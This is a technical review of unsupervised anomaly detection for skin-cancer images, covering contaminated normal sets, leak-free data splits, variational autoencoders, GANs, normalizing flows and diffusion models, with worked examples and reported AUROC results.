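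The model's AUROC was 0.967 with these comparisons and 0.956 without them. The practical difference was larger, since at the threshold that caught 80% of the cancers, a clinician would examine about 51 lesions per cancer found if the model used the comparisons and about 73 if it didn't.

Even so, only 28% of melanomas had the highest risk score of any lesion on the patient, and 21% ranked outside the patient's top 5%. For a patient with 243 lesions, the median in the test data, a melanoma outside the top 5% would rank below at least 12 other lesions. A detector that learned only what is unusual would have even less information to use.

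### Mislabelled cancers in the normal set

Unsupervised anomaly detection still requires someone to decide which images are normal. *Exploiting Structural Consistency of Chest Anatomy for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) argues that such methods are therefore not strictly unsupervised. Burgert and colleagues call the same approach "semi-supervised". Even the ugly-duckling systems needed people to outline or mark lesions by hand so that the software could learn to find them.

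Benign labels can be wrong because doctors do not biopsy every harmless-looking mole. In the 2024 competition's training data, 99.7% of the lesions were labeled benign without a biopsy. Most of these are surely benign, but any melanoma among them would probably be one that looked harmless. A detector trained to treat it as normal would learn to accept the kind of melanoma that doctors already overlook.

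Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues (2022) measured the damage in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning*. They trained an autoencoder on healthy brain scans, added scans with tumours to the training set, and tested how well it separated new tumour scans from healthy ones:

| Tumour scans in the normal set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.935 |
| About 3% | 0.889 |
| About 6% | 0.835 |
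| About 12% | 0.804 |

The autoencoder had learned to rebuild tumours as well as healthy tissue, so the difference between an image and its reconstruction no longer revealed the tumours. In HAM10000, 3% of the nevi would be about 200 images. The drop might be smaller for skin, because part of it may have come from the model also learning the general look of the tumour dataset, which supplied both the added scans and the test scans.

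Melanomas in the normal set may also be a bigger problem for detectors trained on one patient, if that patient has few lesions. A single melanoma makes up 10% of the normal set when the patient has ten lesions, but only about 0.5% when the patient has 182.

The effect of abnormal images in the training set varies by method. In tests on photographs of industrial products, *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) replaced 16% of the normal training images with defective ones. The best detector's AUROC fell only from 0.892 to 0.847, and a weaker method improved. The chest X-ray method kept its AUROC above 0.8 even when half the training images were abnormal. It compares small patches, and most patches of an abnormal X-ray still look normal. Comparing patches may help less with a close-up of a mole, where the lesion can fill much of the picture.

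One remedy is to remove suspicious images during training. Every five passes through the data, Behrendt and colleagues dropped the scans whose reconstruction error exceeded 1.3 to 1.5 times the overall training error. This clearly helped when 6% or 12% of the scans had tumours, but the filter removed more healthy scans than tumour scans. In a skin dataset, it might remove unusual but harmless moles, and the detector would then flag similar moles in the clinic. A doctor could instead review the images the filter picks out.

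*Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses several models trained on different parts of the data to decide which images to remove before training the final detector. *RDDPM* (Moradi and Paynabar, 2025) keeps all the images but gives large errors less influence on training. With contaminated industrial images, this raised the AUROC for locating defects only from 0.76 to 0.78. Neither method requires knowing in advance which images are mislabelled, but a melanoma that closely resembles a nevus would be hard for either to detect.

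### Splitting the data without leaks

Researchers usually split their images into a training set, a validation set for tuning the model's settings, and a test set. Roy and colleagues set out rules for splitting them fairly when the model is tested on unseen diseases.

No patient should appear in more than one part of the data. Otherwise the model may recognise a patient's skin, or a second photograph of the same lesion, and the lesion will look more familiar than a new patient's would. Crops from one photograph need to stay together for the same reason. Burgert and colleagues, for example, cut 160 of their normal images from 36 photographs.

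The diseases used for tuning must also differ from those in the test. If a team picks the settings that best detect melanoma and then reports how well the detector finds melanoma, the disease is no longer unseen, even if the model never trained on a melanoma image. Published benchmarks often use the same diseases for both. Roy and colleagues kept them separate, with 68 rare conditions for training, another 66 for validation, including dermatofibroma, and another 65 for testing.

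The parts should contain similar numbers of rare conditions and cases, with a similar mix of risk levels and skin types. If the tuning diseases were mostly harmless rashes and the test diseases mostly cancers, the team would choose settings suited to flagging rashes rather than cancers. A mix of risk levels in the test set also lets researchers report results for dangerous diseases separately, although 64 high-risk cases allow only a rough estimate.

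Repeated tuning can inflate results even when the tuning and test sets share no patients. In the 2024 competition, teams could check their scores on one set of patients before the final test on another, and some did so hundreds of times. Of the final entries, 95.5% scored higher on the first set. Kurtansky and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, where teams fit their models too closely to the first set of patients, though the final set may also have been harder.

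Keeping the rare diseases used for training or tuning out of the test may make a detector look slightly worse than it would be in a clinic, where some patients will have those diseases. Roy and colleagues accept this because the stricter test measures how well the detector does its intended job of finding diseases it was not trained or tuned on.

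## Training and scoring a variational autoencoder

After choosing and splitting its normal set, a team needs a model that can learn from the images without diagnoses. The first such model that researchers tried in dermatology was the variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of network that Mohseni and colleagues later trained on one patient's moles. A VAE trained on nevi should reconstruct a new nevus well and other lesions badly, so the size of its errors can serve as the anomaly score.

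### Encoder, latent variables and decoder

A VAE consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the image from that list. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 values, because each pixel has a red, green and blue value. Lu and Xu used 300 latent variables, or about one for every 164 values in the image.

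The latent variables are too few to store a whole photograph, so training on nevi pushes the network to use them for whatever varies most from one nevus to the next, perhaps colour, size and position. The decoder's weights store what nevi have in common. Nobody decides in advance what each latent variable represents.

An ordinary autoencoder's encoder outputs one value for each latent variable. A VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each one, and the program draws a value from the normal distribution (bell curve) they describe. This makes the VAE a probability model, so engineers can use it to estimate how likely an image would be if the lesion were a nevus.

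### From probability to a training loss

The derivation uses these symbols:

- x is the image, written as a list of pixel values.
- z is the list of latent variables.
- p(z), the prior, is the distribution the model assumes for z before any image arrives. Lu and Xu used independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- p(x|z), which comes from the decoder, is the probability density of image x given the latent variables z.
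- q(z|x), which comes from the encoder, is the distribution of z for image x.
- p(x) is the density that the whole model gives to image x. An unusual image should have a low p(x), so −log p(x) is a natural anomaly score.

To get p(x), one would have to add up the contributions of every possible z:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

With 300 latent variables this is far too much to compute, and nearly every z would produce an image nothing like x. The encoder narrows the search to plausible values. Multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) leaves the integral unchanged but turns it into an average over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. If E stands for that average, then

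log p(x) = log E[ p(x|z) p(z) ÷ q(z|x) ]

The next step relies on Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 100, the base-10 logarithm of the average is 1.7, while the average of the two logarithms is 1. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x|z) ] + E[ log p(z) − log q(z|x) ]

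The last average is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior and is zero when they match. The result is the evidence lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

To turn the bound into a loss, Lu and Xu assumed that each pixel value varies around the decoder's output x̂ with a fixed standard deviation σ. Under that assumption, −log p(x|z) equals ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ 2σ² plus a constant, where ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all pixel values. Raising the bound then means lowering ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ 2σ² + KL. Multiplying through by 2σ² and writing β for 2σ² gives the training loss:

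loss = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² ] + β × KL

So β sets the weight of the KL term and also implies an assumption about noise. Lu and Xu scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1 and set β to 0.01, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.07. With a β of 1, σ would be about 0.71, more than a third of the whole range.

Training works by calculating how a small change in each network weight would change the loss, but a random draw in the middle of the network prevents that calculation. The program therefore draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and computes z = μ + ε × s, where μ and s are the encoder's mean and standard deviation. If μ is 1, s is 0.5 and ε is −0.4, then z is 0.8. Because all the randomness is now in ε, the loss changes smoothly with μ and s.

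### A score worked out by hand

Take an image with only four pixel values and one latent variable:

| Original | Reconstruction | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

The squared error is 0.06. For a latent variable with mean μ and standard deviation s, the KL term against the standard normal prior is

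KL = ½ × (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

For a latent variable with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL term is ½ × (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it would be 0. If there are several latent variables, the program adds up their KL terms.

At a β of 0.01, the anomaly score is 0.06 + 0.008, or about 0.07, nearly all from squared error. At a β of 1, the score is 0.88, nearly all from the KL term.

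If the third pixel instead falls on a black dot with a value of −0.5, the decoder still outputs 0.5 because it learned from lesions without such dots. That one pixel adds 1.00 to the squared error. With a β of 0.01, the score rises to about 1.03, roughly fifteen times what it was. A dark hair across an ordinary nevus would have the same effect.

### Lu and Xu's detector

Lu and Xu believed theirs was the first study to use a deep generative model for anomaly detection in dermatology. They trained the VAE on 6,369 nevus images for 40 passes through the data. They tested it on 250 of the remaining 336 nevi and 100 images of each of the six other diagnoses in the ISIC 2018 data.

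They compared six anomaly scores. Three came from the loss: the reconstruction error alone, the KL term alone, and both together. The other three were versions of the same scores based on a tighter bound on log p(x). The table gives the AUROC for the first three, averaged over five runs:

| Disease | Reconstruction error | KL term | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 0.872 | 0.441 | 0.864 |
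| Melanoma | 0.862 | 0.690 | 0.861 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.795 |
| Benign keratosis | 0.792 | 0.472 | 0.783 |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.682 | 0.398 | 0.671 |
| Vascular lesion | 0.662 | 0.487 | 0.651 |
| All six | 0.779 | 0.491 | 0.771 |

The overall AUROC of 0.779 for the reconstruction error depends on the mix of diseases. Lu and Xu weighted the six diseases equally. If the diseases appeared in the same proportions as in the full dataset, where melanoma and benign keratosis dominate, the AUROC would be about 0.82.

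This was a promising result for 2018, since the model had learned nothing about any disease. However, Lu and Xu did not compare it with a simple method. They wanted to use principal component analysis, a much older way of compressing data, but found the images too large for it.

#### The KL term

The KL term did no better than guessing overall, and it ranked dermatofibromas as more ordinary than nevi about 60% of the time. Lu and Xu blame the term's small weight (β = 0.01). It hardly affected training, so little kept the latent variables of ordinary nevi close to the prior. Distance from the prior was therefore a poor indicator of whether a lesion was a nevus.

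Raising β to 1 made detection worse. Lu and Xu concluded that forcing the latent variables towards an overly simple prior left the model less able to represent the images. Lowering β to 0.001 made the calculations unstable and brought no significant improvement.

The KL term can work well on other kinds of images. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders*, Zimmerer, Isensee and colleagues (2019) varied the settings of VAEs trained on pictures of clothing and on healthy brain scans. In most settings, the KL term detected anomalies better than the reconstruction error did. The reconstruction error did better mainly when the model was severely constrained, for example by having few latent variables. Zimmerer and colleagues' default setting gave the KL term far more weight in training than Lu and Xu's did, which may account for much of the difference. But Lu and Xu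 do not report how the KL term alone performed at a β of 1, so their study does not show whether it would have worked on skin at that setting.

#### The tighter bound

The evidence lower bound can lie well below log p(x). Lu and Xu therefore also tried the bound from the importance weighted autoencoder, which averages over several draws of z *before* taking the logarithm:

log p(x) ≥ E[ log ( (1/K) × sum over K draws of p(x|z) p(z) ÷ q(z|x) ) ]

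With one draw (K = 1), the importance-weighted bound is the same as the ordinary bound, and with more draws it moves closer to log p(x). Lu and Xu used 15 draws. The full score had an AUROC of 0.771 with either bound, while the reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.777 with the tighter bound and 0.779 with the ordinary one.

A better estimate of log p(x) improves the AUROC only if it changes the order of the images. If the estimates for nevi and melanomas rise by similar amounts, the order stays the same. The squared error was probably also much larger than any difference. An average error of 0.1 per pixel value adds about 490 to the loss of a 128 by 128 image. At a β of 0.01, 300 latent variables with a KL term of 0.82 each would add about 2.5.

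#### The two rarest diagnoses

Dermatofibromas and vascular lesions are the rarest diagnoses in the dataset, and the detector did worst on both. Their rarity can't be the direct cause, because the model wasn't trained on images of any of the six diseases. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the AUROCs for melanoma and dermatofibroma differ by 0.18, while sampling error with 100 images per disease would shift each by only about 0.05 to 0.07 in either direction.

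The lesions' appearance is a more plausible reason, though Lu and Xu did not test it. The squared error grows with sharp contrasts and irregular detail, which many melanomas have. A dermatofibroma is often a pale, fairly even patch, and a vascular lesion can be a smooth red or purple blob. A decoder that produces blurry images can reproduce both quite well.

Poor detection of a harmless dermatofibroma matters little in itself. But Merkel cell carcinoma also tends to be a smooth red-purple lump, so in a photograph it may look more like a vascular lesion than a melanoma. The score of 0.86 for melanoma is therefore a poor guide to how well such a detector would find Merkel cell carcinoma.

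#### Tuning on the test diseases

Lu and Xu judged their values of β by how well the model detected the diseases, so their choice of settings was not fully unsupervised. They mention no separate set of diseases for tuning, so the reported AUROCs may be somewhat too high. They also don't mention keeping each patient's images together when splitting the nevi.

Zimmerer and colleagues object that such tuning contradicts the purpose of unsupervised detection because it relies on labelled anomalies, which a clinic would not have for a disease nobody anticipated. In their clothing experiment, adjusting a single setting for one left-out class raised the KL term's AUROC to 0.82, well above that of the reconstruction error.

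### When the model also reproduces the anomaly

Reconstruction error works as an anomaly score only if the model reconstructs unfamiliar lesions poorly. Training does not guarantee this, because the loss penalizes poor reconstructions of nevi but not good reconstructions of other lesions.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reproduce points arbitrarily far from its training data. Suppose every normal example is a pair of equal numbers between 1 and 3, such as (1, 1) or (2.5, 2.5). The autoencoder needs only one latent variable, the position along the diagonal line. It will then copy (100, 100) without error, because that point lies on the same line. It will rebuild (3, 2) as (2.5, 2.5), with a squared error of 0.5, so (3, 2) gets the higher anomaly score even though it is much closer to the normal examples.

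Real autoencoders are not linear, but Bouman and Heskes found the same behaviour in nonlinear ones, on artificial data and images. The models also rebuilt points that lay between groups of normal examples. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, explain this second case geometrically. If some normal points lie on the horizontal axis of a graph and the rest on the vertical axis, a linear model that copies both groups must also copy every other point on the graph. In the same way, a model that has learned flat brown moles and raised pink ones might rebuild a lesion that combines features of both, even if no mole looks like that.

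In an extreme example, Guo, Gichoya and colleagues (2021, *CVAD*) trained a plain autoencoder on images of benign skin lesions and then gave it X-rays of filters implanted in a large vein. The AUROC was 0.013, so the X-rays nearly always received *lower* anomaly scores than the benign lesions. Large smooth grey areas are probably easy to reconstruct, whatever the training images showed.

One response is to use fewer latent variables, so that the model has no room for unfamiliar detail. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) proves that a suitable number stops an autoencoder from copying its input. The paper acknowledges that its method chooses the best number using the evaluation results, which brings back the tuning problem. Bouman and Heskes found that anomalies could still go undetected with few latent variables.

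The best number of latent variables also differs between kinds of image. When Cai and colleagues reduced an autoencoder's latent variables from 16 to 4, its AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.729 on a chest X-ray dataset but fell from 0.745 to 0.678 on the ISIC 2018 skin images.

Yamaç and colleagues try to add the missing penalty during training. They alter normal examples slightly, then train the model to produce output close to the original and far from the altered version. This needs no images of real anomalies. But there is no guarantee that it works for changes unlike those used in training, and it is hard to know in advance which small changes to a nevus would resemble a rare cancer.

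### When the model fails on hair and other normal detail

The opposite failure, reconstructing a normal image poorly, produces false alarms. A network of limited size cannot reproduce every detail of a normal image, and it reproduces sharp edges and fine lines worst. Lu and Xu's model gave blurry reconstructions even of nevi. Hair is a particular problem because each strand is thin, dark and in a different place in every photograph. The latent variables have little room to record where each strand lies, so a hairy but harmless mole can get a high score.

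According to Cai and colleagues, reconstruction errors on normal parts of an image can be larger than those on an abnormal part of moderate brightness, even if the model has rebuilt the abnormal part as healthy tissue. More latent variables let the model reproduce hair and fine texture more accurately, which reduces the errors on normal parts, but they also let it reproduce a melanoma more accurately, which makes the melanoma harder to detect.

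One option is to remove distracting detail first. Mohseni and colleagues removed hairs and the surrounding skin before their VAE processed each lesion. They note that this also deprives the model of a clue, since a hair growing out of a lesion can be a sign that the mole has been there since birth.

Mohseni and colleagues also avoid the reconstruction error, by ranking lesions by their distance in latent space from the patient's average lesion. Lu and Xu's KL term also depends on latent distances, but it measures them from a prior fixed in advance instead of from the average of real moles. That may be why Mohseni and colleagues had more success, although they were also solving a different problem. Bouman and Heskes caution that an anomaly can have latent variables close to those of normal images, so the distance score can fail too.

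### Remedies tried on skin images

Several remedies change the training task or the error measure. In *Context-encoding Variational Autoencoder for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Zimmerer, Kohl and colleagues (2018) covered random squares of healthy brain scans and trained a VAE to fill them in. They combined the reconstruction error with the KL term, because a VAE can rebuild an image perfectly from very unusual latent variables. The method reached an AUROC of 0.95 on a brain tumour dataset.

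When Cai and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder to fill in covered squares of the image, its AUROC on the ISIC 2018 skin dataset rose only from 0.745 to 0.750, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. A brain tumour usually occupies part of an otherwise normal scan, so the surrounding tissue indicates what should be there, but a dermoscopic image of a melanoma has no healthy mole underneath for the model to restore.

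Two other remedies for the two failures did worse than the plain autoencoder on the same images. One restricts the decoder to combinations of stored normal patterns so that it cannot rebuild unfamiliar ones, and its AUROC was 0.691. The other estimates the uncertainty of each pixel and gives errors less weight where uncertainty is high, as it might be along a hair. Its AUROC was 0.701, perhaps because uncertainty is also high along a melanoma's irregular edges. Comparing brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, instead of comparing single pixels, raised the AUROC to 0.770.

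#### The cascade autoencoder

Guo and colleagues tackled the blurry reconstructions by linking two VAEs in a cascade. The first learns the overall appearance of the image. The second takes intermediate results from the first VAE's encoder and decoder and learns the finer detail. The two outputs together form the reconstruction.

The team then trained a separate classifier to distinguish real benign images from the cascade's reconstructions. Some of the reconstructions came from slightly altered latent variables, which gave the classifier a wider range of near-copies to learn from. The final score is the average of the rescaled reconstruction error and the classifier's estimated probability that the image is an anomaly. The rescaling keeps the reconstruction error from dominating the score.

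They tested this on a melanoma dataset with 32,541 benign and 584 malignant images, treating the benign ones as normal:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.673 |
| VAE | 0.676 |
| Cascade without the classifier | 0.616 |
| Cascade with the classifier | 0.750 |

The cascade made sharper reconstructions than the VAE but was worse at finding cancers, presumably because it had become better at copying both malignant and benign lesions. All of the improvement came from the added classifier. Deep SVDD, which doesn't reconstruct images, did almost as well, scoring 0.740.

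With an AUROC of 0.750, the detector raises many false alarms. At the threshold Guo and colleagues judged the best compromise, it flagged 77% of the malignant lesions and 38% of the benign ones. In a clinic with the same proportion of cancers as the dataset, it would flag about 27 benign lesions for every cancer it caught. The team chose that threshold using the test labels, so the detector might do worse in a clinic. The same detector reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a far-OOD test, in which it had to separate skin lesions from photographs of birds.

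Imon Banerjee, one of the cascade's designers, later helped extend it. *Anomaly Detection using Cascade Variational Autoencoder Coupled with Zero Shot Learning* (Ramasamy, Patel and Banerjee, 2023) adds a network that converts the latent variables into semantic attributes, meaning properties that people can describe in words. Zero-shot learning uses such descriptions to handle categories that have no training images. A skin system might describe a tumour as red, smooth and raised even if it had no name for the disease. The team tried the method on skin images and chest X-rays, but the abstract gives no detection scores. The approach also depends on choosing attributes that distinguish diseases missing from the training images.

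## Scoring with GANs, normalizing flows and diffusion models

A VAE produces blurry reconstructions and gives only a lower bound on how likely an image is. Engineers have tried three other kinds of generative model to get around these limits. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce sharper images, and normalizing flows calculate an exact likelihood. Diffusion models also produce sharp images and are easier to train than GANs, but they can take hundreds of steps to score one photograph.

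### f-AnoGAN

A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator rates how real an image looks. If all the training images show nevi, the generator has to produce increasingly convincing nevi to get a good rating.

A generator cannot score a photograph on its own because the list of numbers that would produce that photograph is unknown. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (2017) introduced AnoGAN, a detector for retinal scans that searches for this list. AnoGAN starts with a guess and adjusts it until the generated image is as close as possible to the real one. It must repeat this search for every new image, which the review *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) identifies as the method's main drawback.

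Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), in *f-AnoGAN*, replaced the search with a third network, an encoder. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Train the generator and discriminator on normal images.
2. Train the encoder to turn an image x into a list of numbers from which the generator produces a close copy, x̂.
3. Score a new image by comparing x with x̂.

The score adds two differences:

score = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖²

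The first term is the squared pixel error, as in an autoencoder. In the second term, f(x) stands for the discriminator's internal values when it processes the image. If the copy places a hair slightly to the left of the real one, the pixel error can be large, while these internal values may hardly change.

Unlike a VAE's decoder, which learns to copy images, f-AnoGAN's generator learns only to produce realistic ones. Given a melanoma, it should therefore, in principle, produce the most similar nevus it can. This can also cause false alarms, because the generator may not match a nevus that is unusual but harmless. Cai and colleagues add that GANs are hard to train and can memorise their training images.

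The encoder makes scoring much faster than AnoGAN's search, but f-AnoGAN still needs about 6.9 billion arithmetic operations per image, while the plain autoencoder in the same comparison needs 30 million. The extra computation did not improve detection on the ISIC 2018 skin images, where f-AnoGAN had an AUROC of 0.739 and the autoencoder 0.745.

### Generated images as stand-in anomalies

A GAN's discriminator can score an image without reconstructing it, but it is trained only to separate real images from generated ones. Once the generated nevi look real, that training no longer helps it learn the boundary of the normal set.

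Shen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfeit Anomaly Using Generative Adversarial Network for Anomaly Detection*, solved this with adGAN, a method that collects images from the generator at intermediate stages of training, when they resemble normal images but still contain mistakes. It then retrains the discriminator to separate this "fake pool" from the real images, as *Learning normal appearance for fetal anomaly screening* (2020) describes. adGAN scores a new photograph by running it through the discriminator once.

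The retraining also uses a "concentration loss", which penalizes a large standard deviation in the discriminator's ratings of normal images. If the discriminator rates three normal images 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, where higher means more normal, an abnormal image rated 0.5 would look more normal than the third. Bringing the normal ratings closer together makes this kind of overlap less likely.

adGAN reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the ISIC 2016 skin images, according to Burgert and colleagues, but its normal set was skin without lesions. The result therefore shows only that adGAN can tell a pigmented lesion from bare skin. Guo and colleagues' cascade, which used a similar classifier, reached only 0.750 on the harder task of separating malignant lesions from benign ones.

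A partly trained generator might also produce fake images with smeared textures or odd colour patches that no disease causes, and a discriminator could learn to recognise those instead of signs of disease.

#### A patch-based successor

Jingkun Chen and Jianguo Zhang, who helped design adGAN, later worked on a method that uses reconstruction again. In *Unsupervised Patch-GAN with Targeted Patch Ranking for Fine-Grained Novelty Detection*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) cover parts of a normal image and train a network to fill them in. A discriminator compares the result, patch by patch, with the original. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the patch errors, in which the patch with the largest error has a weight of 1.1 and the others 1.0.

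They trained on 34,104 normal samples from ISIC 2016 and tested on 3,000 normal and 3,000 abnormal ones:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.591 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.950 |
| Patch-GAN without the extra weight | 0.954 |
| Patch-GAN with the extra weight | 0.958 |

A one-class support vector machine, a much older method that draws a boundary around the normal examples, comes within 0.01 of the best result, although that result looks like a dramatic improvement over the autoencoder. It is also unclear from the description of the data whether "normal" means healthy skin or a benign lesion, so the task may again be only to find a lesion.

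#### Stand-in anomalies for healthy skin

SimpleNet, the better of the two detectors in Burgert and colleagues' study of healthy skin, also learns from artificial anomalies but does not need a generator. A network trained on everyday photographs converts each small area of an image into a list of numbers called features. The program adds random noise to the features of healthy skin and trains a small discriminator to separate the altered features from the originals. The discriminator then scores each area of a new image, and the highest score becomes the image's anomaly score.

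Burgert and colleagues trained SimpleNet and the autoencoder on just 250 photographs. They chose the best version of each using a validation set of 20 normal and 42 abnormal images, so the selection depended on examples of disease. The test set had 76 normal and 148 abnormal images.

They also produced maps showing which parts of each image had raised the score. SimpleNet's maps were coarse but usually marked roughly the right area. The autoencoder's maps were more detailed, but the diseased images it scored highest had very dark shadows at the border, and the maps barely marked the disease. Such images raise the AUROC even though the detector reacted to the shadow.

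### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow converts an image into a list of latent variables of the same length, using only reversible steps. No information is lost, so there is no reconstruction error to measure. Engineers train the flow so that normal images produce latent variables that look like draws from a standard normal distribution. They can then calculate the density of any image with the change-of-variables formula:

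log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here f(x) is the vector of latent variables for image x, and p_Z is the standard normal density. J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of each latent variable with respect to each pixel value. The absolute value of its determinant, |det J(x)|, measures how much the flow stretches the space around x.

A one-pixel "image" shows why the formula includes the stretching. Suppose the pixel's value varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the normal set. The flow f(x) = 2x doubles the standard deviation to 1, as required. It maps a pixel value of 0.5 to a latent value of 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. The original values occupy half the width, so the density at 0.5 is twice as high, or 0.484.

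For a full image, J(x) has billions of entries, and calculating the determinant of an arbitrary table of that size would be hopeless. The RealNVP design avoids this by splitting the values into two groups, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

b × s(a) + t(a)

where neural networks compute the scale s and the shift t from a. The step is easy to reverse, because a is still available for recomputing s and t. The determinant is simply the product of the scales. Many such steps with different groupings make up a flow.

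A normalizing flow scores an image in one pass through the network, using −log p(x) as the anomaly score. A flow on raw pixels is still slow for a single-pass method, because it cannot compress the image along the way. *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection* (Schmier, Koethe and Straehle, 2022) reports 162 milliseconds per image for Glow, a well-known flow, but 11.4 milliseconds when another network first reduced the image to 128 features.

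### Why an unfamiliar image can look more likely

Exact likelihood often fails as an anomaly score. As Schmier and colleagues recount, Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that low-level image statistics dominate the likelihood. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) describe a flow trained on pictures of clothing that assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. They found that flows learn how nearby pixels relate to one another, along with general-purpose transformations that have little to do with the training images.

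A rough calculation shows how smoothness can outweigh everything else in the likelihood. Suppose neighbouring pixel values in photographs of nevi typically differ by about 0.1, and the model treats each difference d as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Each difference then lowers the log-likelihood by d² ÷ 0.02, which averages 0.5 per value for an ordinary nevus.

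An unfamiliar lesion might be smoother, with neighbouring values that typically differ by only 0.05. Its penalty then averages 0.125 per value. Over the 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 colour image, this smoothness raises its log-likelihood by about 18,400 units relative to the nevus. Unless the model penalizes the lesion's shape and colour by more than that, it will score the lesion as more familiar than the moles in the training set. This could plausibly happen with a Merkel cell carcinoma, which is often a smooth lump.

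Kirichenko and colleagues improved detection by changing the networks inside the coupling steps, which forced the flow to learn more about what an image shows. They also found that properties that help a flow generate realistic images can make it worse at detection.

#### Typicality

One repair is to flag images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. A simple version of this typicality score is

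|log p(x) − average log p for the normal set|

The smooth lesion in the example lies about 18,400 units above the average, so it would now get a high anomaly score. The weakness of this method is that it reduces the whole image to one number. A lesion smooth enough to gain 18,400 units and oddly coloured enough to lose about as many would be scored as typical, while a blurred photograph of a harmless mole would get a high anomaly score.

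#### Likelihood ratios

Another repair uses a second model, trained on contrasting images, to cancel out the low-level statistics. If p is the density from the model of normal images and q is the density from the other model, the familiarity score is

log p(x) − log q(x)

Both models score smoother images higher by similar amounts, so subtracting one score from the other should largely cancel this effect. Some researchers have trained the second model on altered copies of the normal images, and others on a broad collection of everyday pictures.

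Schmier and colleagues point out that the ratio becomes unreliable where both densities are tiny. For example, if normal data are centred on (1, 1) and contrasting data on (0, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the log ratio at a point (a, b) is a + b − 1. It equals 1 at the centre of the normal data but 99 at (50, 50), so a point far from both datasets is scored as more familiar than a typical normal one.

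Their alternative trains one flow to raise the likelihood of normal images and lower that of contrasting ones. They prove that, if p is the density of normal images and q that of contrasting ones, the flow learns p − q wherever p is larger and a density close to zero elsewhere. At a point such as (50, 50), p and q are both tiny, so their difference is too, and the point gets a low familiarity score.

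One test used deer as the normal class. When the contrasting images came from a broad collection, the ratio and the new method both had an AUROC of about 0.97 for separating deer from other animals and vehicles. When the contrasting images showed only horses, the AUROC fell to 0.756 for the ratio and 0.93 for the new method, and an ordinary flow trained without contrasting images did better than both. This would be a reason not to use melanomas as the only contrasting images for a skin detector meant to find other cancers.

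How much the repairs would help with skin lesions is an open question. Kirichenko and colleagues' clothing example and Schmier and colleagues' experiments did not involve skin disease, and Cai and colleagues' comparison on ISIC 2018 did not include a flow. On a dataset of retinal scans, three flow-based detectors had published AUROCs between 0.941 and 0.982. But Cai and colleagues' plain autoencoder reached 0.964 on the same dataset, which they consider too easy to show differences between methods.

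### Noising and denoising an image

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to normal images and teaching a network to predict the noise. In a common design there are 1,000 noise levels. At level t, the noisy image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

where x is the original image, ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The loss is the squared difference between ε and the network's prediction of it. By subtracting a little predicted noise at a time, the program can turn a noisy image back into a clean one.

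To score a new photograph, the program

1. adds noise up to a chosen intermediate level,
2. removes the noise step by step, with the network filling in whatever was lost, and
3. compares the result with the original photograph, pixel by pixel.

The noise should hide an abnormal feature but leave the normal parts clear enough to guide the restoration. The network should then replace the abnormal feature with something normal, because it has only restored normal images.

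The choice of noise level decides whether this works. With the noise schedule that several of these detectors use, the two multipliers in the formula are:

| Noise level | Multiplier of the original image | Multiplier of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

At noise level 100, a melanoma would still be easy to see, and the network would probably restore it. At level 500, the network might well draw an ordinary mole instead. But when given a harmless mole at that level, it would also have to generate new hairs, dots and fine pigment lines. These would not match the real ones, so the harmless mole would have a large error too.

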